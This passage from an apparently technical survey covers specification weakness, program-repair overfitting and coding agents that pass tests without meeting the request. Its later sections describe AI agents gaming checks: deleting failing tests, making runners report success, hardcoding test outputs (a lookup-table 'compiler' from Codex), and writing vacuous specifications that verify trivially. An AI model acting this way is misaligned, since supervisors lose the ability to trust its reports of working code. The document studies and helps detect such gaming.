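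Designers can also check the assumption before synthesis starts. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, argue that an assumption is meaningful only if the environment can fulfill it whatever the controller does. A synthesizer can test this by swapping the roles and trying to build an environment that always fulfills A. If one exists, no controller can force A to be false. But Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. In the maze, for example, the assumption about the other robot fails the test because our robot can block the corridor, although it's a reasonable assumption about a robot with work to do.

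A vacuity check examines the finished controller instead. The simplest version tests whether the assumption holds in at least one run. The controller from slugs would fail, because it traps or shuts out the other robot in every run. However, a controller that blocked the corridor only sometimes would pass.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore also require that, after every finite sequence of moves, the environment still has some way to fulfill its recurring goals. Their algorithm produced the sensible controller for the maze. The designer can't get the same effect by adding a clause to the formula, because the requirement concerns what could still happen as well as what does happen. The algorithm needs four nested levels of repeated calculation instead of the usual three, but in both cases the running time grows as n² for n states. The method applies only to a restricted class of specifications,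 called GR(1), and some tasks may have no controller that meets the extra requirement. The controller also doesn't have to help the other robot, only leave it a way to succeed.

Blocking the environment isn't the only problem. Bloem and colleagues describe an air traffic controller that a synthesizer has built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the assumption is false and the controller may stop serving any of them. Nothing in A → G makes it better to serve most of the planes. The standard formula treats three of the four possible outcomes as equally good, and Bloem and colleagues compare it with two alternatives:

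| Outcome | Standard | Prefers the guarantee | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, G true | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A false, G true | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A true, G false | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A false, G false | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order within each column matters. The robot in the corridor gets the best possible score under the standard rule and the worst under the cooperative one.

Quantitative objectives extend this idea by scoring every correct controller so that the synthesizer can choose the best one. For example, a controller may have to answer two kinds of request without ever granting both at once. Many correct controllers also issue grants that nobody requested. The designer can assign a penalty to each unnecessary grant and have the synthesizer minimize the total, which is much less work than listing every situation in which the controller should grant nothing.

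The designer then has to decide how to combine scores within a run and across runs. Most methods judge a controller by its worst case. In the maze, suppose the score is how often our robot visits its upper goal. In the worst case the other robot parks in the corridor, so every controller scores zero, including the sensible one. Counting only runs in which the other robot reaches its goals doesn't help, because the blocking controller has no such runs, so nothing can lower its score. Bloem and colleagues doubt that a single number can express how desirable a system is. The score is also a specification, so the designer can leave something out of it too.

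Bloem and colleagues conclude that each approach they review falls short of at least one of four aims. A controller should meet its guarantees whenever the assumptions about its environment hold, do as well as it can when they fail, keep trying when it can't be sure of success, and let the environment fulfill those assumptions.

### Specifications written by language models

Dafny, Verus and Lean are tools for writing programs together with specifications and proofs. Verus works on Rust programs. A specification usually consists of a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. In Dafny and Verus, a constraint solver does much of the proving, while in Lean someone normally has to write the proof.

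Language models can now write the program, the specification and the proof. When one model writes all three, a weak specification makes the proof easier. In an extreme case, the specification has no postcondition, and the verifier has little to check beyond whether the program is well formed and terminates.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found this extreme case to be the norm in one setup. They reproduced an earlier pipeline that translates programming problems into Dafny, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples on HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. A high verification rate can therefore be little evidence that the programs are correct. The example in the pipeline's prompt also had no postcondition, so the result is little evidence of what the model would do if asked for a full specification.

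Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a condition defined in a separate specification. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the postconditions, since one written directly into the program can be just as good, and a reference to a separate condition can be worthless. In one of their examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition refers to a condition called MaxCorrect that accepts any non-negative number, so a program can return 0 for [5, 3, 7].

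Models also write weak specifications when asked for strong ones. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same valid input. They examined 359 specifications labeled strong in the VeriEquivBench benchmark, each from a file with a single method, and proved that 252 (70.2%) were weak. The label meant only that a language model had written the specification when asked for a strong one.

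One of these tasks was to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. The postcondition required only that the answer be at least zero. Silva and colleagues replaced the program with one that returns 0, and Dafny verified it. The original program returns 462 when the ladder's only rung is at height 463 and the maximum step is 1.

Models probably write weak specifications less than 70.2% of the time, because Silva and colleagues could use only programs that Dafny had verified, and programs with weak specifications are easier to verify. A weak specification is not always a mistake, since some tasks have several acceptable answers, but 0 is not an acceptable answer for that ladder.

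Weak specifications can spread when models translate them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a Lean specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, that constrained only the length of the result. The Verus translation had the same gap.

Human experts make similar mistakes. *CLEVER* (2025) is a Lean benchmark in which people wrote a reference specification for each of 161 problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit it and found flaws in 80 of the specifications. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 48 cases, the flaw came from how someone had expressed the requirement in Lean. The most common slip was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" would become "the list is not empty and the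 result is its largest element", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty.

Other flaws made the specifications too weak, and the proofs often failed to expose these flaws. Each of Sosso and colleagues' agents proved programs correct against 24 to 34 of the flawed specifications. Comparing the reference specifications with ones the agents had written themselves exposed most of the flaws.

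*CLEVER* tests a model's specification by asking for a proof that it is equivalent to the reference. In the benchmark's definition, two specifications P and Q are equivalent if every program f satisfies both or neither:

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

If no program can satisfy P and no program can satisfy Q, the equivalence holds regardless of what P and Q require on other inputs. Claude proved two such vacuous equivalences. Comparing P and Q separately for each input would prevent this, as would requiring a program that satisfies P and one that satisfies Q. The test can also be too strict. For 13 problems, the agents' specifications followed a defensible reading of the request that differed from the reference, so no proof of equivalence was possible.

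The audit also gives some grounds for optimism. In *CLEVER*'s original evaluation, models wrote an accepted specification and a proven program for only one of the 161 problems. In the audit, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 feasible problems, counting any specification that was a reasonable reading of the request. The agents themselves judged which readings were reasonable, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. Current models can therefore often write good specifications for short, self-contained functions. Larger systems are harder to specify, even for specialists. Silva and colleagues describe how researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests in IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. The altered system still passed verification because its specification did not require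 the system to carry out each request exactly once.

### Testing the specification itself

A specification can be tested much like a program. The tester takes an input with its known correct output and checks that the specification accepts the pair, then changes the output and checks that the specification rejects the altered pair. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts the correct outputs, and measures its completeness by the share of altered outputs it rejects. In the sorting example, the specification "in order" passes the soundness test because it accepts [1, 2, 3] for the input [3, 1, 2], but it also accepts the incorrect outputs [ ], [0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 1].

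Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, built a Lean benchmark of 189 problems with tests of this kind, typically five correct cases and 12 altered ones per problem. (They use "sound" and "complete" the other way round.) In one problem, the program has to remove the element at position 2, counting from zero, from the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The specification has three requirements, and there is an altered output for each:

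| Output | Requirement it violates |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4, 5] | None (the correct output) |
| [1, 2, 4] | The list gets shorter by exactly one element |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Elements before the position stay the same |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Elements after the position move one place to the left |

If a model omits a requirement from its specification, the specification will accept an output altered to violate that requirement. Preconditions need tests too, because an overly strict precondition means the program doesn't have to handle difficult inputs. For example, a model might require the position to be less than the length of the list minus one. The program would then not have to work for the last element, and a test that removes the last element would expose the mistake.

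The best model that Ye and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification that passed in both directions for 52.3% of the problems. This result is from 2025, and the audit of *CLEVER* suggests that newer models do much better on problems of this size.

Such tests can find errors that experts miss. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it strong, but an empty result always satisfies it. The correct version also requires the result to include every element that occurs in both lists.

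Many specifications contain phrases such as "for every number", so a computer can't evaluate them by trying all the cases. Lahiri proposes giving the verifier the specification with a specific input and output, and having it check symbolically whether the pair satisfies it. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) similarly uses Dafny to check the specification against test cases before the program runs. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark for verified Rust code, includes a tool, Post2Exe, that tests whether postconditions are complete. It turns a postcondition into a runnable check and applies it to correct and altered outputs.

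Vempaty and colleagues applied *VeriContest*'s checks to 1,316 samples from their own pipeline. All had passed Dafny verification and hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed the full set of checks, which also covers preconditions and postconditions. So even when a program is correct and has a proof, its specification may be inadequate. If someone changes the program later, a weak specification may let a new bug through.

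One can test a specification without known correct outputs by altering the program. *MutDafny* (2025) presents a tool that makes small changes to a Dafny program and checks whether each altered version still verifies. If one does, the specification may be too weak, or the change may not have affected the program's behavior. Silva and colleagues' tool therefore runs the original and altered programs on the same inputs and reports a weakness only if their outputs differ. To show that a specification is strong, it uses Dafny to prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must give the same output.

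The simplest alteration is to replace the whole program with one that returns default values, such as 0 or an empty list. This exposed 68.7% of a sample of 431 weak specifications. *AxDafny* (2026), which presents a system that writes verified Dafny code, applied a similar check to its benchmark after a manual review of the specifications. In the 234 cases where the check applied, no program that returned constant or empty outputs passed verification. Running this check on every specification a coding agent writes would be sensible, since it requires no knowledge of the correct outputs.

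All these tests have limits. Lahiri notes that the altered outputs should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make, which are hard to know in advance. An altered output may also be acceptable. If the order of the two Smiths doesn't matter, a specification that rejects one of the orders is too strict.

Tests based on altered programs also can't show whether the specification describes the right task. Lahiri gives the example of the request "remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A specification of either reading can determine the output completely and reject every altered program that behaves differently. Tests with expected outputs don't help if the same model wrote them from the same wrong reading, as could happen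 with CodeT, so someone has to ask the user what the output for this list should be.

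## Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Most software has no formal specification. Developers check it with tests, which cover only some inputs. A program overfits when it passes the tests used to build or select it but fails on other inputs that matter. The term comes from machine learning, where a model can fit its training data closely and still do badly on new data.

Much of the evidence comes from automated program repair. A repair tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes every test pass. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the correct output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the defect. Plausible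 and correct patches differ in the same way as consistent and intended programs.

### Why a search finds wrong programs

Suppose a program gives the wrong output on 1% of inputs. It passes one random test with probability 0.99 and 100 independent random tests with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The tests will therefore probably catch this program. But if a search tries 1,000 such programs, about 366 of them will pass. In general, if M wrong programs each fail on a share ε of inputs, the expected number that pass n random tests is

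M · (1 − ε)^n

The same test result can be good evidence for one program and poor evidence for another. Suppose a careful programmer gets a program completely right 80% of the time and otherwise leaves an error that affects 1% of inputs. If the program passes 100 random tests, the chance that it is right rises to 92%. Now suppose a search considers programs, and only one in 1,000 is right while the rest are wrong on 1% of inputs. If a program from this search passes the same 100 tests, the chance that it is right is 0.27%.

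More tests help, and the number needed grows slowly with the number of wrong candidates. If each of 1,000 wrong candidates fails on one input in 100, it takes 688 random tests to bring the expected number that pass every test below one. With a million such candidates, it takes 1,375. Rare errors are more of a problem. If each of the 1,000 candidates fails on only one input in 1,000, it takes about 6,900 tests.

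A good tester picks unusual cases on purpose rather than at random, which catches more errors than this calculation suggests. But many features have only one test or none, so a search can find a program that passes the tests and still gets those features wrong.

### Patches that delete the problem

GenProg repairs C programs by making small random edits that delete code or copy it from elsewhere in the same program. It favors edits that pass more tests, combines and alters them, and stops when a version passes every test. RSRepair makes similar edits but searches at random, and AE searches in a fixed order. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large programs.

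Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches that these three tools had produced:

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

Most of the patches weren't plausible, although the tools were supposed to accept only patches that passed every test. The scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A patch could break PHP so badly that the script crashed, and GenProg would count the crash as a pass. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches were plausible.

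Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. This usually happened when the only test of a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so removing the feature made every test pass. In one case, libtiff had a faulty check for numbers too large to store. A test covered a case where the check wrongly reported an error, but no test covered a case where it should report one. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code.

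Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali to test how well deletion alone would work. Kali can only delete a statement, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, so it did at least as well as each of the other tools. For two of those three defects, the developers' own fix also deleted an "if" statement.

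Kali is a useful baseline, like the programs that return default values and so expose weak formal specifications. If a tool that only deletes code can pass the tests, passing them is poor evidence of a repair. Kali's patches often point to the code that needs changing, even when the patches are wrong.

Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests against those as well, it found none, which a supervisor would still prefer to a wrong patch that looks right. One likely reason GenProg found no correct patches is that it could not express them. A later tool, SPR, searches a space that contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches are also in GenProg's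 space.

Finding more correct patches required a larger search space and information beyond the tests. Prophet, a successor to SPR, learned from past human patches which features successful fixes tend to have, and ranked its candidates accordingly. It found correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects. Flash Fill likewise uses a learned function to rank its candidate programs.

### Judging patches with a second set of tests

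Qi and colleagues had to judge each patch by hand. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting automatically by building patches with one set of tests and judging them with another. The study used 998 buggy versions of six small C programs, all written by students in an introductory course. Each program had two sets of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's requirements. The other came mostly from KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a reference solution.

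GenProg and RSRepair (the study uses its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) used the instructor's tests to repair the programs, and each found at least one patch for nearly 60% of them. By definition, these patches passed all the tests the tool had used. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the averages were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for RSRepair. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

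The students overfitted too. They could submit their code as often as they liked, and each time they learned how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but not what the tests were. Their final versions failed some of the held-out tests, and the difference between the students and the tools was not statistically significant. The students had read the requirements, which the tools couldn't do, so the result is evidence about beginners as much as about the tools.

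Smith and colleagues also show how one patch went wrong. The assignment was to return the median of three numbers, and a student's program returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Using KLEE's tests, GenProg added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first and no earlier rule applies. It also deleted part of an earlier condition.

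| Input | Median | Student's program | After GenProg's patch | In the tests GenProg used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | nothing | 1 | Yes |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | nothing | 6 | No |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | No |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | No |

The first row is the only one of KLEE's six tests in which the second number is smaller than the first. GenProg therefore had only one example of this case, and "return the third number" gives the expected output for it. The patched program passes all six of KLEE's tests but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than the student's original program.

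KLEE's tests exercised every branch of the reference solution, but many repeated the same number, which hid errors in the order of the comparisons. Across the study, patches built with KLEE's tests generalized much worse than patches built with the instructor's tests. Larger samples of the instructor's tests also produced better patches than smaller samples did.

Two simple remedies for overfitting did little. GenProg can trim a patch to the smallest change that still passes the tests, but trimmed patches overfitted as much as untrimmed ones. Smith and colleagues also ran several of GenProg's patches for the same bug together and returned the most common output. This didn't help significantly, because the patches tended to make the same mistakes. AlphaCode's way of choosing programs is also weak when the programs share mistakes.

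### Richer languages and more careful search

A tool that can write more kinds of program can fix more bugs, but can also write more wrong programs that pass the tests. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) define the potential for overfitting as the number of programs in the language that fit all the examples but violate the full specification. Expanding the language can't reduce this number, because every wrong program in the original language is also in the expanded one.

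A language that can express only one function needs no examples, but it is useless for almost every task. If a language can instead express every function from four possible inputs to "yes" or "no", there are 2^4 = 16 candidates. Each new example rules out half of those that remain, so after three examples two are left, and they disagree about the fourth input.

Padhi and colleagues also prove "no free lunch" theorems for counterexample-guided synthesis. For any number m and any synthesizer of this kind, a sufficiently expressive language contains a solvable task that the synthesizer can't complete with m counterexamples, no matter which ones it receives. A different synthesizer could complete that task but would fail on another.

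They measured the effect with LoopInvGen, a synthesizer that looks for a condition that stays true throughout a loop and can help prove the program correct. The table shows one task in six languages, each including everything in the rows above it.

| What the language adds | Candidates checked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of equality | no solution found | |
| "Greater than" and "less than" | 19 | 0.32 s |
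| Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

The synthesizer reached the same answer in the fourth and sixth languages, but in the sixth it first tried conditions such as (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which fitted the examples so far but were unlikely to hold in general. When a richer language slowed LoopInvGen down, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of cases and rose in 27%, so the delay came mainly from having more programs to search rather than from overfitting.

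In this setting, overfitting only wastes time, because the verifier rejects every wrong candidate. A repair tool that has only tests would return the first candidate that passes them, even if it is wrong.

Padhi and colleagues address this by running the synthesizer in several languages at once and taking the first solution. Each of the five synthesizers they tested then failed on fewer of the 180 tasks. Running several copies takes a lot of computation, so they also built a version that searches the languages together in a single process. It was five times as fast on average as the winner of the relevant track of a 2018 synthesis competition. But the method relies on the verifier to reject a simple program that fits the examples only by chance.

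Symbolic repair tools can also overfit, even though they work out what a patch has to do instead of trying random edits as GenProg does. Angelix, one such tool, replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown value, calculates which values would make the tests pass, and then builds an expression that produces them. Suppose x is 1, y is 2 and the expression must equal 1. Both "x" and "y − x" would work, but if the original code was "x − y", Angelix prefers "y − x" because it is closer to the original.

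In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) tested Angelix with its own synthesizer and two others, and also tested an older tool, SemFix. They used 651 programs from a programming contest and some of the student programs from Smith and colleagues' study. The table shows how many of the patches failed at least one held-out test.

| Tool | Student programs | Contest programs |
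|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with an enumerating synthesizer | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

These figures count patches, whereas Smith and colleagues' 75% was the share of held-out tests that a typical patch passed, so the two studies don't show which kind of tool overfits more. They do show that calculating a patch from the tests doesn't prevent overfitting, because the tests are incomplete even when the calculation is exact.

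Using more of the available tests reduced overfitting only slightly. On the student programs, 84% of Angelix's patches overfitted with a quarter of the instructor's tests, and 79% with three quarters. Le and colleagues note that these tools return the first patch that passes, and suggest generating several and ranking them.

On nine bugs from real Java projects, choosing the patch that at least two of three synthesizers agreed on gave the developers' own fix seven times, more often than any one synthesizer did. In one of the two failures, two synthesizers agreed on a wrong patch and outvoted the correct one. Voting worked better than it had for GenProg, perhaps because the patches came from different synthesizers.

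### Generating tests without knowing the right answers

A computer can easily generate new inputs, but it usually can't determine the right outputs. Some repair methods get those outputs from people, as do synthesizers that query their users. Others look for errors that a program can detect without the right output.

*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) presents Opad, a filter for patches to C programs. Opad creates new inputs by randomly altering those in the existing tests. It then runs the patched program on them and checks for crashes and memory errors, such as reading memory that the program has already released, because these are faults in any program, whatever its purpose.

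Opad rejects a patch only if the patched program does worse than the original on some input, for example by crashing where the original did not. Rejecting a patch whenever the patched program crashes would be too strict, because a large program usually has other bugs that the patch was not meant to fix. That rule would have rejected correct patches for about half of the bugs in the study.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches, or 75%. However, SPR had produced 238 of the rejected patches for a single libtiff bug. Without them, Opad rejected 83 of 189, or 44%. It also rejected the correct patch for that bug. The original program stopped early because of the bug, while the corrected one kept running until it reached an outdated check elsewhere in the code and crashed. Opad also rejected correct patches for two other bugs.

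With Opad filtering its patches, SPR correctly fixed 12 bugs instead of 11. The additional fix was for a condition in libtiff that compared a number with 1 instead of 2. One of SPR's earlier candidates added "and false" to the condition, so the code behind it never ran. Opad rejected 13 wrong patches before SPR reached the right one. If a filter misses even one wrong patch earlier in the search, the tool returns that patch instead. The bigger limitation is that Opad can't detect a wrong answer if the program doesn't crash or misuse memory.

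Another source of expected outputs is the buggy program itself, which is usually right on most inputs. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, separate two ways a patch can overfit. An incomplete fix leaves the program wrong on some inputs the bug affected, and a regression makes it wrong on inputs it used to handle correctly. Their method, UnsatGuided, runs the buggy program on new inputs and records its outputs as tests. Some of these tests will be wrong because they record the bug, so UnsatGuided adds the tests one at a time and drops any that leaves the repair tool unable to find a patch within a time limit.

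Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a small program that should add 1 to inputs from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others. The buggy version subtracts 1 from 5, 6 and 7 as well. A repair tool has to find the right range, and the result depends on which inputs the developer has tested:

| Inputs the developer tested | Range in the patch | Still wrong on | Test recorded from the buggy program | Effect |
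|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 7, 10 | 1 to 9 | 8, 9 | 8 → 7 (right) | The range shrinks to 1 to 7 |
| 0, 1, 6, 8 | 1 to 6 | 7 | 7 → 6 (wrong) | None, because the patch already passes it |

In the first row, the patch introduced a regression, and the old program's behavior on 8 was enough to correct it. In the second row, the fix was incomplete. The old program is wrong on exactly the inputs that still need fixing, so its outputs can't help correct the patch, and the new test confirms the mistake.

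Results on 224 real bugs in Java programs followed this pattern. UnsatGuided reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs where the original patch had caused them. It broke no patches that were already correct and led to some additional correct ones. But it did very little for incomplete fixes, and Yu and colleagues argue that this limit applies to any method that generates tests in this way. Somebody still has to specify what should change, because the old program is only evidence of what should stay the same.

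### Repair by language models

Language models can read the bug report as well as the tests, and they have seen a lot of human code. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) measured how much they still overfit, using 449 real issues from Python projects. A system called Agentless wrote a patch for each issue, and another system used the issue's description to write a test that was supposed to fail on the old code and pass once the issue was fixed. The researchers then judged the patches with the projects' own tests, which the models had not seen.

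Of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. Passing the generated test was useful evidence that a patch was correct, since 78% of the Claude patches that passed it also passed the hidden tests, while Agentless with Claude resolves about 51% of issues on the larger benchmark these issues came from. But a supervisor who accepted every patch that passed the generated test would have accepted a bad one more than a fifth of the time.

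When a patch did not pass at first, Ahmed and Shinnar let the model see the results and revise the code or the test up to 15 times. Claude produced 22 more pairs of code and test that agreed, but 14 or 15 of these patches (the paper gives both figures) failed the hidden tests. The overall share of overfitted patches rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o. The revised patches probably came from harder issues, since they had already failed once, and this may explain part of the increase. The model may also have used the results to make the code pass the test without fixing the underlying bug.

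One issue was about inconsistent single and double quotation marks in astropy, an astronomy library. The model's revised code called a text replacement function three times to produce the output the test checked for. To pass a test, some other patches accessed parts of the code meant to be private, which could create a security risk.

If the model tailors its code to the test, hiding the test might help. Ahmed and Shinnar tried this and also withheld extra hints, such as which line was probably at fault. The table shows how many revised patches passed the generated test and how many of those failed the hidden tests.

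| What the model saw while revising | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The test and the hints | 15 of 22 (68%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| The hints only | 13 of 18 (72%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Neither | 8 of 14 (57%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Fewer patches passed the test when it was hidden from the model, but the share that overfitted did not clearly fall. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The model still learned after each attempt whether its code had passed. Repeated attempts with that feedback are a form of search, so the selection arithmetic still applies.

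Revision helped slightly on balance. With the test and the hints visible, seven of Claude's revised patches passed the hidden tests. One of those issues had been resolved before the revision, and two other patches that had been correct became wrong, so the net gain was four issues out of 449. This is better than the earlier tools did on programs that already passed most of their tests, where a patch was more likely to do harm than good.

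Better tests greatly reduced overfitting. When Ahmed and Shinnar showed the models the project's own tests for the issue and hid only the tests for existing behavior, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. Some of the improvement is automatic, because the revealed tests were also used to judge the patches. Even so, the number of issues Claude resolved rose only from 229 to 243, out of 449. The project's tests are also incomplete, so the true rate of overfitting could be higher than any of these figures.

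Both models are now old, and newer ones fix far more issues. That should reduce overfitting caused by lack of skill, since more of the candidates will be right to begin with, but the failures on *SpecBench*'s held-out tests show that the problem remains. Ahmed and Shinnar also found an easily measured warning sign. The generated tests ran an average of 90% of the changed lines in overfitted patches, compared with 95% in good ones. The difference is too small to identify individual bad patches, but reviewers could sensibly start with changed code that no test runs.

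## Coding agents that meet the check and miss the request

The only feedback a repair tool such as GenProg gets is which tests a patch passes. A coding agent can often open the test files, read the expected answers and edit almost anything in its workspace, so it has more ways to pass without doing what the user asked. A supervisor needs to tell these ways apart because they have different causes and leave different evidence.

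### Overfitting, special-casing and tampering

Suppose a user asks for a function that reports whether a number is prime, and the visible tests try 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. An agent could pass with a bad program in three ways:

| Behavior | What the agent does | What a supervisor would find |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting without an exploit | Checks only whether 2 or 3 divides the number | A general rule that is wrong for 25 and some other inputs |
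| Special-casing | Answers "yes" for 2, 3 and 7 and "no" for everything else | Code that lists test inputs and is wrong for 5, 11 and every larger prime |
| Tampering | Deletes the tests that fail, or makes the test runner always report success | Altered files, and failures once someone restores the originals |

Held-out tests can expose all three, but a failed held-out test doesn't show which one occurred. Someone has to look at the code and the workspace to find out. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists signs of special-casing, such as code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test files. Reviewers need some judgment to interpret these signs, since a legitimate prime checker may also treat 2 separately. Running the program on inputs close to the tested ones helps to distinguish special-casing from legitimate branches.

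To detect tampering, the supervisor can compare the test files with a saved copy and rerun the originals in a clean environment. The comparison has to cover more than the test files. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents setting up software wrote their own replacements for missing packages, and some tests passed only because of these replacements.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses a rule to separate the two exploits, tampering and special-casing. Each task has five tests, one of which contradicts the written specification, so a correct program must fail it. If the agent edited the test file, that is tampering. If its program passes the contradictory test after the researchers restore the original file, that indicates special-casing. The rule can still misclassify a few tricks, such as a Python function that returns an object defined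 to equal anything it is compared with. This object would pass the restored tests even though the program doesn't check for specific inputs.

### What the SpecBench gap measures

*SpecBench* doesn't try to separate these behaviors in its main measurement. It scores each program by the difference between two pass rates:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

In the SQL database task, for example, the visible tests cover SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY separately, and the held-out tests combine them in a single query. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. *SpecBench* counts any positive gap as reward hacking.

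The gap tends to be larger on larger tasks. In the paper's analysis, the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The abstract gives the figure as 28 points and doesn't name the statistic. The average gap also grew, but 27 points is not the growth in a typical run. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000.

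This loose trend may also have causes other than size. Seven of the nine tasks under 10,000 lines are in Python, but none of those with 25,000 lines or more are. These larger tasks are almost all in C, which is harder to write correctly, and they include compilers and an operating system kernel.

The most striking program in the study special-cased the visible tests. OpenAI's agent Codex, asked to build a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

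An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method, AIDE, generates many versions and favors the ones that score best on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup table. Such a search is likely to pick a program like the lookup table even if the agent writes only one in a long run.

### Gaming or failure to generalize

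When the researchers inspected a selection of the programs with a gap by hand, they found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together. In the SQL database, for instance, the code for GROUP BY couldn't find columns that the separate code for JOIN had created. *SpecBench* says that this was not deliberate reward hacking, although such failures count as reward hacking in its gap measure.

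Weaker models had larger gaps, almost entirely because they did worse on the held-out tests. They may game the tests more, but they would also have larger gaps if they simply wrote worse code. Suppose two agents pass every visible test without gaming any of them, and each feature has a fixed chance of still working when a test combines it with others. If that chance is 95% for the stronger agent and 80% for the weaker one, they will pass 86% and 51% of the tests that combine three features, leaving gaps of 14 and 49 points.

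Two further results favor the second explanation. In one experiment, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents could already build working systems but lacked a reason to, the gap should have shrunk on most tasks. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL database, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The researchers conclude that some combinations are hard to implement.

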